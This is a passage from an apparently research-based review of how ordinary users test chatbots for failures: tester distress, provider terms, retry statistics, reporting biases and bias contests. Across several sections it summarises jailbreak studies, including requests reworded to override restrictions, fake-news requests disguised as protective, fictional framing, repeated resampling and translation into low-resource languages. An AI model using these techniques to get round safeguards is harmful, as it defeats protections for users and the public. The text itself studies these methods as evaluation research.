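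Participants had mixed feelings about both success and failure. One was hurt by the replies but proud of having obtained them. Another was relieved when an attempt failed, because the chatbot's defence of people like her seemed right. Most said they would take part again. They felt they had become more critical of AI and had helped to protect others, and some thought they could ask sharper questions than someone who had never faced the prejudice. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisers also count a good reply as an achievement, so that testers can succeed without being insulted.

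The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the distress came from reading attacks on participants' own groups, from reading nasty material of any kind, or from 45 minutes of hard work. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants to see how long the effects lasted.

The choice of participants makes it hard to estimate how much distress testing would cause other people. The advertisement warned of offensive content, and the researchers turned away seven of the 117 volunteers for showing signs of trauma. This left people who expected to cope, so the figures may understate the distress for those who stay away. But the researchers also looked for people whom the stereotype had already hurt, and testers without that history might feel much less distress.

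Participants in the study had a trained observer, a breathing exercise afterwards and a $38 fee. Someone testing at home has none of these, but can close the window at the first unpleasant reply and isn't expected to continue for 45 minutes. Informal testers therefore most likely stop early or avoid the subjects that hurt them. If so, chatbots' prejudices may get the least attention from the people best able to recognise them, though nobody has measured whether that happens.

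### Having to invent the harm

Unlike content moderators, who review posts written by others, people who test a chatbot for abuse usually have to think of abusive content themselves. Park and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, name this burden as one of the main limits on testing by users.

The Korean participants said that to write a convincing scene, they recalled how people had belittled them, worked out which words had stung and tried to get the chatbot to use them. Some wrote as a person who despised graduates like them. One felt guilty about presenting other people's humiliations as her own and said that writing the prompts went against her values. Another, whose attempts had failed, was ashamed of having tried so hard to get a chatbot to say he was inferior.

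Testers bear this burden even if the chatbot behaves perfectly, because they have already written the ugly message by the time it replies. The burden may keep decent people from testing the most serious subjects. Someone who would happily ask a chatbot about a car wash may not want to type a racist question, even to learn whether the chatbot would reject it. An AI tool that suggests messages could do some of the writing. But Park and colleagues built theirs mainly to widen the range of things people try, and its users must still read each suggestion and decide whether to send it.

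### What the rules forbid

Users also accept a company's terms when they open an account, and the terms of three leading providers forbid much of what informal testers do.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Both are listed under "Protect people", alongside terrorism and weapons development. Users who break the rules may lose access or face "other penalties", but can appeal. OpenAI does not define safety testing there, and elsewhere on the page it permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. Taken literally, though, the ban covers anyone who probes ChatGPT's safeguards without an invitation, as informal testers do.

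OpenAI forbids users to test ChatGPT's safety uninvited, but it does require them to check for mistakes. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before they use or share it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits deliberately bypassing Claude's restrictions, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization". The company may respond with a warning, slower service, suspension or a permanent ban. Running into a block is not in itself a violation, and the company invites users to report output that seems inaccurate, biased or harmful. Users can report a prejudiced reply they come across, but they may be breaking the rules if they set out to get one.

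Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars "manipulating the model to contravene our policies", but Google may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes. According to a help page on the policy, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. That is a large risk for someone who only wants to test a chatbot for fun, although Google notifies users of violations and lets them appeal against restrictions.

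These documents set out what the companies may do, but not how often a company closes an account over a few curious questions, or how many people hold back for fear of it. Two findings from the UK survey suggest that fear of a ban was not a major deterrent in 2024. Two-thirds of the people who met a refusal pushed back. And 693 of the 906 weekly users were not sure whether they could stop the company from training its models on their conversations. People who know so little about the terms they have accepted are unlikely to know the rules on testing, and so are unlikely to be deterred by them.

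The rules probably have more effect on people who test openly and repeatedly, because these people have read the terms or have more to lose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that strict terms and the threat of legal action discourage independent researchers. It proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to take legal action against people who evaluate its models in good faith and in the public interest, if they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to close their accounts for this work. The paper also argues that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their own rules at the time.

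There are serious objections. Good faith depends on a person's purpose, which a company can't read from a message. Grosse and Ebert likewise note of their own findings that playful behaviour may be hard to tell from a real attack. A criminal could claim, when caught, to have been doing research, and if the company had to wait for an outside judgement before closing the account, the harm might already be done. If the company makes the decision itself, honest testers again depend on its judgement. A voluntary promise also protects testers only if the company is willing to keep it.

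The proposal would also do little for many ordinary users, because it protects only people who follow a disclosure procedure. Someone who tries a few questions one evening and posts the funniest reply hasn't followed one and probably doesn't know one exists. The exceptions companies already offer are unlikely to cover casual testers either, because few people would fill in a form out of passing curiosity. OpenAI approves particular partners case by case, and Anthropic has application schemes for certain professional uses.

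Grosse and Ebert suggest that companies need not defend strictly against every jailbreak, and could sometimes offer a clearly marked experimental mode with looser restrictions. This would suit casual testers better, because they could explore without breaking any rule. But a failure they found there might not occur in the version everyone else uses, and they still would not be allowed to test the safeguards that matter most.

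### What the gender gap shows

Men outnumbered women both among the UK users who had pushed back and among the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. The interviews still offer little evidence that women are reluctant to test chatbots, even though only four of the twelve people approached who were not men agreed to take part.

The researchers had approached those twelve because they were already practitioners. Eight declined an interview, and their reasons are unknown. They may have been busy, or may not have wanted to be recorded on video talking about attacks on AI. A woman who posts about such attacks under a nickname might have particular reasons to keep her name out of a study. Inie and colleagues do not report how many men declined, so it isn't clear that women were more reluctant. They attribute the imbalance partly to these refusals and partly to how they found people.

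The UK survey is better evidence of a difference in behaviour, but it does not identify the cause. Men use chatbots more playfully, so they may get more refusals. Grosse and Ebert do not report how many men and how many women had been refused. If far fewer women had, much of the gap could come from women having fewer occasions to test, but if the numbers were similar, the cause would have to be interest, effort or knowledge.

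An invitation may change who takes part. Fourteen of the 20 testers in Kim and colleagues' study were women. The researchers selected and paid them, and the subject was a prejudice that affected them personally, so we can't infer from this how many women would test a chatbot unasked. But these women spent 45 minutes trying to make one misbehave, and most participants said they would do it again.

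## How does retrying after a failed attempt shape what gets found?

People who try to make a chatbot fail often get a sensible reply or a refusal the first time, and what they do next affects which failures they find. In the UK survey, two-thirds of the people who had met a refusal tried again. There are several ways to retry, but the survey included no question about which ones they used.

After any failed attempt, a user can give up or try again. One way to retry is resampling, which means sending the same prompt again or pressing a button for a new reply. This works only because the model picks its words partly at random. A user can also reword the prompt lightly while still asking for the same thing in the same way, or take a new approach, such as putting the request inside a story or giving a different reason for it. The user can retry in the same conversation or in a new one, where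 the model no longer reads the earlier messages.

How to interpret a reported failure depends on whether the user resent the same prompt or reworded it. If the same prompt fails on a retry, it could have failed the first time, and the earlier good reply was luck. If a reworded prompt fails, the user will probably credit the new wording, but chance may be responsible. In Wunderlich's test of the car wash question, 15 of the 53 models gave both right and wrong answers to identical wording. To find out whether the new wording made a difference, a user would have to send both versions many times and compare the results, which is a lot of work for someone testing for fun.

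Inie and colleagues list regenerating a reply and starting afresh as separate techniques. Starting afresh helps because each reply depends on the conversation so far, so an early turn can influence everything after it. One interviewee found that once werewolves had appeared in a story, no further instruction would remove them: "You just have to undo until there are no more werewolves." A refusal early in a conversation may have a similar effect on later replies.

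The interviewees had no clear rule for when to give up. Most of those who did not test for a living spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and stopped when the output seemed good enough. Most interviewees had no system for saving their prompts or the replies, although many thought they should. So most of the failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a failure rate, were lost.

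### Ninety-two people with unlimited tries

The closest look at how people retry comes from an experiment on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get the model to help write a believable fake news story. Participants could try as often as they liked and quit at any time. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but gave no examples, and they told participants to send each attempt in a new conversation so that earlier replies would not affect later ones.

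Participants rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The 46 who gave themselves 5 or less counted as novices, and the other 46 as experts. Of the novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake story, and the chatbot refused every time. Then 21 of them made small changes to the request, such as telling the chatbot to override its restrictions, and those attempts failed too. Only 11 experts began by asking directly. The researchers think the others knew the chatbot's limits well enough not to try this.

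Participants often succeeded once they changed their approach. Most experts borrowed from existing jailbreaks, often copying the key words. The novices knew fewer jailbreaks, and their attempts were more varied. Some novices disguised the request as a way to protect people, an approach the researchers had not identified in the 448 jailbreak prompts they had collected online. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

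Experts still tended to get more detailed answers and to succeed in more than one way, while some novices never succeeded. The researchers let half of each group use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

Yu and colleagues then took 766 failed attempts from the experiment, more than eight per participant, and had a program rewrite each one up to 100 times. It turned 729 into prompts that worked, so a refusal showed very little about what a more patient person could get from GPT-3.5. The other 37 still failed, and all of them were short, direct requests from the early stage when people simply asked.

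The researchers recruited these people, gave them a goal and paid them with a $15 gift card, so they were not informal testers. They all pursued the same request and rated their own expertise. Their success rates can't be applied to today's chatbots. The order of their attempts is more likely to hold, because asking directly and then changing a few words takes the least effort. A user at home who stops at that point will conclude that the chatbot can't be made to comply, though a different approach might have worked. Even people with good reason to check a chatbot may not get that far. The educators whose bots Xiao and colleagues studied seldom tested them iteratively.

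### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose a chatbot fails on a certain prompt with probability *p* each time, and no try affects any other. The chance of *k* good replies in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one failure in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table gives this chance for three failure rates.

| Failure rate of the prompt | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 149 tries |
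|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A few retries are enough to expose a failure that happens one time in five, but almost any user, however persistent, will miss one that happens one time in a thousand. The rarer failure can still matter to the company, because a chatbot that received such a prompt a million times would fail about a thousand times.

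A tester needs about 149 good replies in a row to rule out a failure rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. If the true rate were that high, such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. At the same level of confidence, ten good replies in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

Retrying also affects who sees a failure. Suppose 1,000 people send the prompt with the 2% failure rate. Nine hundred of them try once, and about 18 see a failure. The other hundred try 30 times each, so each has a 45% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 45 do. The 10% of users who retried therefore make up about 72% of those who have seen the chatbot fail.

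If those hundred people resemble the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, the failures that reach the public will mostly be ones that interest enthusiasts. Someone who counts people instead of tries could also report a failure rate of 6%, three times the true rate, because about 63 of the 1,000 people in the example have seen a failure.

### Stopping at the first failure

Many testers stop as soon as they get what they were looking for. Suppose one of them sees the first failure on try *k* and reports that the chatbot fails "one time in *k*". On average, this overstates the failure rate, even though the report counts the good replies as well as the bad one.

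When testers retry a prompt until it fails, averaging the failure rates they report can overstate how often it fails. One tester might see the first failure on the 3rd try and report a rate of 33%, while another using the same prompt sees it on the 97th try and reports 1%. Their reports average 17%, but together they saw two failures in 100 tries, a rate of 2%. The average is too high because an early failure raises it much more than a late one lowers it.

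Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that the first failure comes on try *k* is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1), because *k* − 1 good replies must come before it. Multiplying each possible report, 1/*k*, by its chance and summing gives an average of −*p* ln(*p*)/(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. When the true failure rate is 2%, the average report is about 8%.

That calculation assumes testers never give up, but real testers do. Someone who will try at most ten times can never report a failure rate below one in ten. Among such testers who see a failure, the average reported rate is about 31%. The other four-fifths see ten good replies and most likely post nothing.

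Testers can avoid the error by choosing the number of tries beforehand and reporting every result. A group can also pool its records and divide total failures by total tries, including the tries of members who saw no failure. In the example of the two testers, this gives the correct 2%. Both methods depend on people recording the replies that showed no failure, which few hobbyists do.

### When the tries are not independent

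These calculations assume independent tries, and resampling in fresh conversations comes closest to that. Retries within one conversation aren't independent, because the chatbot's earlier replies become part of the model's input. Rewording doesn't fit the assumption either, because a tester who learns from each refusal may have a better chance every time. If the request is hopeless, a tester who keeps adjusting it may have no chance at all, however large *k* becomes. The maker may also change the chatbot between tries.

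Even with perfect resampling, a tester cannot tell from a chatbot's average failure rate whether retrying a prompt is worthwhile, because prompts differ. Suppose the average over many prompts is 2%. If every prompt fails 2% of the time, 50 tries at each would expose a failure on 64% of them. If instead 2% of the prompts fail every time and the rest never do, 50 tries would expose failures on the same 2% of prompts as a single try.

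Real models seem to lie between these extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which sets how random the output is. A language model then judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of outcome, and the rest got the same outcome all 20 times.

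Answers varied mostly on borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers agreed. By this standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. If the same is true of the chatbots people use every day, someone who resends the same request will mostly discover where the rules are vague and will seldom get a chatbot to break a clear rule.

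Some of this variation came from the measurement. Even with randomness turned off, between 5% and 12% of requests changed outcome. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how the chips do arithmetic and partly to inconsistency in the model that judged the answers.

The amount of randomness in a chatbot's answers matters too, and users of a public chatbot usually cannot see or change it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 harmful requests at different randomness settings. The average chance of getting a harmful answer in one try hardly changed, except at the most random settings, but the chances for individual requests became much more varied as randomness increased. Retrying achieves little when most requests either always work or never do, and more when many work some of the time.

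Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, conclude that success rates from single tries and from the best of many tries measure different things. They liken ranking one against the other to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old drug by how many survive three. A user makes the same mistake by trying a jailbreak up to 40 times on one chatbot and only twice on another, then calling the first chatbot weaker because the jailbreak worked on the 40th try.

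### A hundred answers to the same request

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured what resampling alone can achieve. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as a success for the attacker. The researchers then had it answer each request 100 times, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running such models, and counted a request as successful if at least one answer was a success.

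The success rate depended heavily on who or what judged the answers. When any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, all 50 requests succeeded. The rate was 80% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% with a larger language model that scored whether each answer was specific and convincing as well as whether it refused. One of the researchers read through answers informally and arrived at about 42%.

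The 100% figure was so high partly because some answers were gibberish that contained words from the request. These answers included no refusal, but they would not have helped anyone do harm. In another part of the study, the researchers translated requests into languages with little text online. The success rate was 96% when answers were graded by looking for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the stricter language model graded them. For one of the models tested, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English.

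Judging errors also build up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues describe a judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks. If its errors are independent and each request gets 50 answers, that judge would mark about 39.5% of requests as successful even if the model never did anything wrong. With 100 answers, the share would be about 63%, so a judge that seems reliable on single answers can be nearly useless for picking out the best of a hundred.

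People who test chatbots at home face the same difficulty, because they judge their own tests. Someone who has read 60 refusals and wants a success may judge the 61st reply generously, especially if it sounds confident. A person who asks for dangerous instructions usually has no safe way to check whether they would work.

About half the requests got a harmful answer within 100 tries, but none did on the first try, which suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without eliminating them. The 50% rate does not show how likely a harmful answer was on each try. Every request might have had a 0.7% chance per try, or half might have had a 5% chance and the rest none. Either would produce a rate of about 50% after 100 tries.

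The study used an old, small model without the filters used in public chatbots. The researchers ran the experiment once and did not check the language model's verdicts against independent human judgments. How often resampling works on a current chatbot is still an open question.

Another of their experiments bears on whether it is better to persist with one idea or start again. It compared two kinds of jailbreak on a model called Vicuna, one that put the request in a fictional setting and one that reworded it repeatedly. When fiction got one try and rewording got five separate starting points, each revised up to five times, rewording succeeded 64% of the time and fiction 32%. When fiction got five tries and rewording only one starting point, fiction succeeded 66% of the time and rewording 16%.

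The rewording method lost starting points and tries at the same time, so the experiment can't show which loss caused the drop from 64% to 16%. But the drop fits the experience of the novices in the earlier experiment, who made no progress by adjusting one direct request. It also shows that comparisons of how well different kinds of jailbreak work mean little without the number of tries each one had.

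### Retries that hide a failure

Unlike the users discussed so far, who wanted the chatbot to fail, most people want a good answer, and for them retrying hides failures. A user who gets a bad summary, rewords the request and gets a good one has solved the problem, so nobody reports the bad summary.

Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer to some everyday request 30% of the time, and 1,000 people each keep trying until they get a good one. About 300 of them get a bad answer first, and some get several, so the chatbot produces about 430 bad answers. Yet all 1,000 people end up with what they wanted. This failure can then attract less attention than one that happens 2% of the time, if the people looking for the rarer failure post what they find.

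Users often retry in recorded chats. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of shared conversations with OpenAI's models. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with a correction or extra detail. In another 4.8%, the user repeated the prompt without adding anything. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of users' messages were retries with feedback, which suggests that users in long conversations often still haven't got what they wanted.

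These figures leave out some retries. Jin and colleagues counted a substantially rewritten request as new, so a change of approach would often not appear as a retry. A user who starts again in a fresh conversation also seems to be making a first request, and Deshmukh and colleagues found that people who asked for stories nearly always revised their requests this way.

A second attempt does not always mean that the first reply was bad. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports on an assistant for creative work that people could use either by chatting or by searching a gallery. Among those who chatted, 44.4% reworded a request, compared with 33.1% of those who searched. People who reword a search have usually found nothing suitable, while people who reword a chat request have usually received a design and want to adjust it, for example to "make it bluer". A company that counted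 every rewording as a failure would therefore count some changes in what the customer wanted as chatbot errors.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and marked each message that implied a judgement of the previous reply. They counted rephrasing, pointing out an error, and asking for something the reply had left out as negative feedback. Negative feedback was common in later turns, and praise was rare. When they gave the same task to a language model, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback. Counts that rely on automatic labels, including those of Jin and colleagues, may therefore be quite inaccurate, although the two studies used different models and categories.

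Liu and colleagues also found that refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' replies and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. Most dissatisfied users were responding to an ordinary reply that fell short. Praise was a poor sign of quality, because some of it came from users encouraging a chatbot that had complied with a jailbreak. A company that treated praise as a mark of success could reward its chatbot for breaking the rules.

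### Failures that nobody challenges

Some users neither retry nor complain. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models label 100,000 WildChat conversations, after leaving out jailbreak attempts and conversations that consisted only of a refusal. The models marked 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and most often just left. Sometimes the chatbot answered a slightly different question from the one asked, or gave a false answer with complete confidence.

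The 79% is partly a result of short conversations. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and so had no chance to object to the reply. These users may have been satisfied or may have started again elsewhere, and the logs can't be used to tell which. Among conversations with more than one message from the user, 50% of failures still came without a sign, and a company that watches only for complaints would miss them.

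Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to newer models. The share of replies with a failure fell from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still labeled invisible. This is good evidence that chatbots have improved, but it reveals very little about whether users have become better at noticing mistakes, because no user read the new replies.

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model rate how skilfully people used a chatbot in about 27,000 conversations. They excluded two large groups of near-identical chats, which left about 21,000. The most skilful users refined their requests and questioned the replies, while the least skilful mostly accepted what they got. Failures appeared in 64% of the most skilful users' conversations and 24% of the least skilful users'. But 59% of the most skilful users' failures were visible,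 compared with 12% of the least skilful users'.

Part of this result is built into the method. A person's skill rating depended on whether they pushed back, and a failure counted as visible largely because someone did. Skilful users also set harder tasks, which gave the chatbot more chances to fail. Even so, a company that learns about failures from users' objections will hear mostly from people who are good at using chatbots, and least from those who accept wrong answers without question.

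An experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, offers a hint about what kind of reply makes people try again. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with replies that were correct, false or, for most participants, sometimes a refusal. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and refusals scored nearly two points below the average of correct and false answers. Participants noticed that the false answers were less accurate, but still liked them better than no answer.

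Explaining refusals improved their ratings only when refusals were rare. People who received two refusals in 18 replies rated them 1.23 without a reason and 1.91 with one. For people who received four, giving a reason made no significant difference.

The experiment measured satisfaction, not retrying, and an annoyed user might close the window instead of trying again. Participants could not reword a question or ask it again, because the researchers had prepared every reply in advance. The researchers also wrote every refusal as an inability to answer, sometimes because of missing or conflicting information. People may react differently when a chatbot turns down a request as harmful.

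If dissatisfaction does lead people to retry, most of their retries would be attempts to get past refusals, and so would test the chatbot's restrictions. Yet refusals were only a small fraction of the replies in the logs that Liu and colleagues studied. A plausible false answer leaves users fairly content, so they would usually not try again.

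## Which failures do self-selected testers find, and which do they miss?

Although many failures pass without complaint, users have also found some that a company's own tests had missed. In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a wide picture of a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to the part that a program predicted people would most want to look at. Twitter's crop showed the user, who had lighter skin, and cut out the colleague.

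The user swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Another user put Barack Obama at one end of a long picture and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other, and Twitter displayed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that the program might be selecting McConnell because his tie was red and Obama's was blue, a tester swapped the ties, and Twitter still displayed McConnell. People also tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before introducing it. After the protests, it promised to rely less on the program and give users more control.

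*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain its title term, which means people detecting and investigating a system's harmful behaviour through their day-to-day use of it. This often begins by accident and turns into testing. The Twitter users needed examples to compare and other people to suggest explanations and rule them out, but they did not need to know how the program worked.

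### What experts overlook

Shen and colleagues also describe a company team that spent many months removing racial and gender bias from a program that writes captions for pictures. After its release, users complained that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The team had worked on the biases it already had in mind, which didn't include religious bias.

In another case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" in English when the message addressed people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Finding this error took someone who could read both languages and had a reason to write that message. An in-house tester could have found it, but only by thinking to test a Persian message of condolence to people of one of those countries.

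Some failures depend on circumstances that are hard to imitate in advance. Testers may not foresee how people will use a system, and they may lack the background to recognise an insult or a mistake. What people consider acceptable also changes after testing ends. Park and colleagues point out that no fixed group of testers can cover everything people might type into a chatbot.

The 15 cases collected by Shen and colleagues show that users can find such failures, but not how many they miss or how often their suspicions are wrong. The team started from cases they knew and searched the news and social media for more, so most of the cases had already attracted attention. Some of the users were also experts. Latanya Sweeney, who discovered that Google showed ads linking her name with an arrest record, was a professor of government and technology.

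None of the 15 cases involves a chatbot either. A picture-cropping program normally crops the same picture the same way each time, so a tester can change one detail and see what difference it makes. When a tester tries this with a chatbot, the answer may change only by chance.

### A contest to expose bias

Pennsylvania State University tested how well lay people could find bias in chatbots and image generators in a three-week contest in late 2023. Students and staff submitted prompts that had drawn a biased reply from any AI tool, with a screenshot and an explanation of the bias. The four winners shared $2,500. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) analysed the entries, and the university announced the results under the title *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*.

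The contest had 52 participants and received 75 valid prompts. Since each screenshot showed only one reply, Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce the biases on nine language models. They left out nine prompts, mostly for poor quality. They turned 35 of the others into a choice between two options and kept 31 as open requests. For the open requests, a language model judged whether each reply showed the bias. By their criterion, 53 of the 66 biases (80%) appeared again.

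That criterion was lenient. An open request passed if any of the nine models gave even one biased reply. A choice between two options passed if any model picked the same option more than 70% of the time, whichever option it was. One entrant submitted the sentence "The doctor yelled at the nurse because he was late" and asked who was late. The chatbot answered "the doctor", and the entrant concluded that it treated doctors as men. On the retest, a model that always chose the nurse would also have counted as biased, although that is the more sensible reading of the sentence. Some of the 53 successes may therefore be consistent answers with no bias.

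The contest also can't show that lay people do as well as experts, because the researchers never ran experts' prompts for comparison. They interviewed nine entrants, identified seven strategies and compared these with techniques described in earlier research. Both included role play and invented scenarios, but the entrants relied more on what they knew about people and society. One with a master's degree in religious studies asked about religion, because one-sided answers were easier to spot there. Another asked ChatGPT for ten love stories and found no gay couple in any of them.

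The contest's entrants seem to have found a few new biases and many familiar ones. The organiser, Amulya Yadav, said in Penn State's announcement that the contest had revealed "a completely fresh set of biases". The winning entry found that models rated a person with clear skin as more trustworthy than one with acne. But Guo and colleagues remark that the biases they reproduced still concerned subjects such as professions, crime and hiring, where researchers had been reporting bias for years.

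The contestants weren't quite informal testers, since the university had set them a goal and offered prizes. They also weren't a cross-section of the public, because all of them belonged to one university, and the nine interviewed included people who studied cybersecurity, computer science or informatics. Still, the contest shows that a plain question can expose a bias without any technical trick.

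### What builders tried and what users did

Researchers can't tell from a list of successful prompts what the testers never tried. To find out, they need to measure coverage, the share of situations arising in real use that the testing has tried. The closest thing to such a measure comes from the chatbots Xiao and colleagues studied. In an online course, 87 educators built 214 of these chatbots, and the platform kept more than 17,000 messages, including both the builders' own trials and later conversations with other people.

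The researchers listed each kind of use that occurred with the 36 chatbots that reached their intended users, and checked whether the builder had tried it on that chatbot beforehand. The builders had tried 91% of the ordinary uses but only six (26%) of the 23 adversarial ones, such as seeking answers or evading detection. Four of those six were probes of the chatbot's boundaries. Users pressed eight chatbots for answers to exercises, but only two of the builders had tried this themselves.

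Handing over the answer accounted for 38% of the failures in users' conversations, but only 4% of the failures the builders had seen. Nearly all the users' cases came from chatbots that had a rule against handing over the answer, and most of the builders had never tried to break that rule.

Testing more did not seem to help. The correlation between the number of test conversations and the later failure rate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the educators tested enough but tested the wrong things. The gap in coverage fits this explanation, but 36 chatbots are too few to be sure, since the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Builders may also have spent longer on chatbots that gave them trouble, which would hide any benefit of testing.

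Even the 91% is generous, because a builder who asked one ordinary question of a certain kind got credit for the whole kind, though another question of that kind might have exposed a failure.

These educators were testing their own chatbots for a course, so the result applies to the public only by analogy. A teacher naturally plays a cooperative student. Someone who enjoys jailbreaks may have the opposite gap, trying dozens of ways around a refusal but never asking for help with a letter. Nobody seems to have measured how well informal testing covers the ways people use a public chatbot, which would require a record of both what testers tried and what everyone else does with it.

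### From failure to report

Suppose that users do run into a failure. Before anyone else hears of it, somebody has to notice what the chatbot did, recognise that it should not have done it, and pass the news on. The expected number of reports is therefore

reports = *N* × *o* × *n* × *r* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of conversations and *o* is the share in which the failure occurs. Of those occurrences, users notice a share *n*. They recognise a share *r* of what they notice as a failure, and report a share *p* of what they recognise.

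The table tracks two hypothetical types of failure across 10 million conversations. Failure A might be a crude insult, and failure B might be a believable but false answer.

| Step | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| It occurs | 1 in 10,000 conversations: 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 conversations: 10,000 |
| The user notices | 80%: 800 | 10%: 1,000 |
| The user recognises it as a failure | 50%: 400 | 20%: 200 |
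| The user passes it on | 25%: 100 | 5%: 10 |

Overall, users report one in ten occurrences of failure A and one in 1,000 of failure B. Failure A gets 100 reports and failure B gets 10, so A looks ten times as common as B even though it is rarer. More users would not correct this, since 100 million conversations would produce 1,000 reports of A and 100 of B, the same wrong ratio.

A company might still be right to fix failure A first if the insult did far more harm than the false answer. But it could not defend the choice by saying that failure A happened more often. To estimate how often each failure happens from reports, it would have to know what share of each users report, and it usually cannot find out.

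### Noticing a failure and seeing it as one

People expect some kinds of failure more than others. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an invented chatbot called Waso. Each read about one of 24 situations, such as a user asking Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. About half read only what the user was doing and had to describe something that could go wrong.

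The most common answers were poor or unsatisfactory output (27.8%) and made-up information (26.7%). Few people mentioned how companies collect and use data or whether they disclose a chatbot's limits, although the researchers had written some of the situations with these problems in mind. One participant described AI as "non biased and fact based".

Li and colleagues think people are most aware of failures they experience directly. A user can see a clumsy answer, but not where the company got its data. In one of the situations, Waso responds to a question about current events with long excerpts from a paywalled news article, which the person asking may see as good service.

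The survey asked for only one failure, so people who wrote about false answers may have known about other problems too. Most participants (93%) already used generative AI, and people who don't use it may have different concerns. Knowing that chatbots invent facts is also much easier than noticing an invented fact, which takes some knowledge of the subject. People often ask a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

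A user may also see exactly what a chatbot did and find nothing wrong with it. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters in each group. Each character chose between two actions in an everyday situation. The researchers searched for situations in which the groups chose differently, and found 506.

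They then showed 306 of these, two at a time, to 500 paid American adults, who chose which more urgently needed a review for bias. Across 8,010 choices, the size of the difference between groups hardly mattered for race or gender but had some influence for political views. People gave more priority to situations with serious consequences and to those in which every member of a group had acted alike.

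Participants' written explanations suggest why a large difference could seem unimportant. Many considered whether the behaviour was plausible for the group, and sometimes set a case aside if it was. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared of anyone who rang the bell, while another thought it "definitely fits". In another situation, all the non-binary characters chose to make their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. This case ranked 276th out of 306 in priority, and one participant called the behaviour believable.

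A stereotype that most users share could therefore go unreported however often a chatbot repeats it. The study probably understates how hard such a stereotype is to notice. The researchers told participants that the characters' choices differed between groups and that the difference was statistically significant, whereas someone using a chatbot at home would see only one character make one choice.

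Still, participants had to choose one situation from each pair, so a low rank does not mean that they thought a difference was harmless. Different people judging the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers analysed explanations from just 88 people.

### Why some failures travel further

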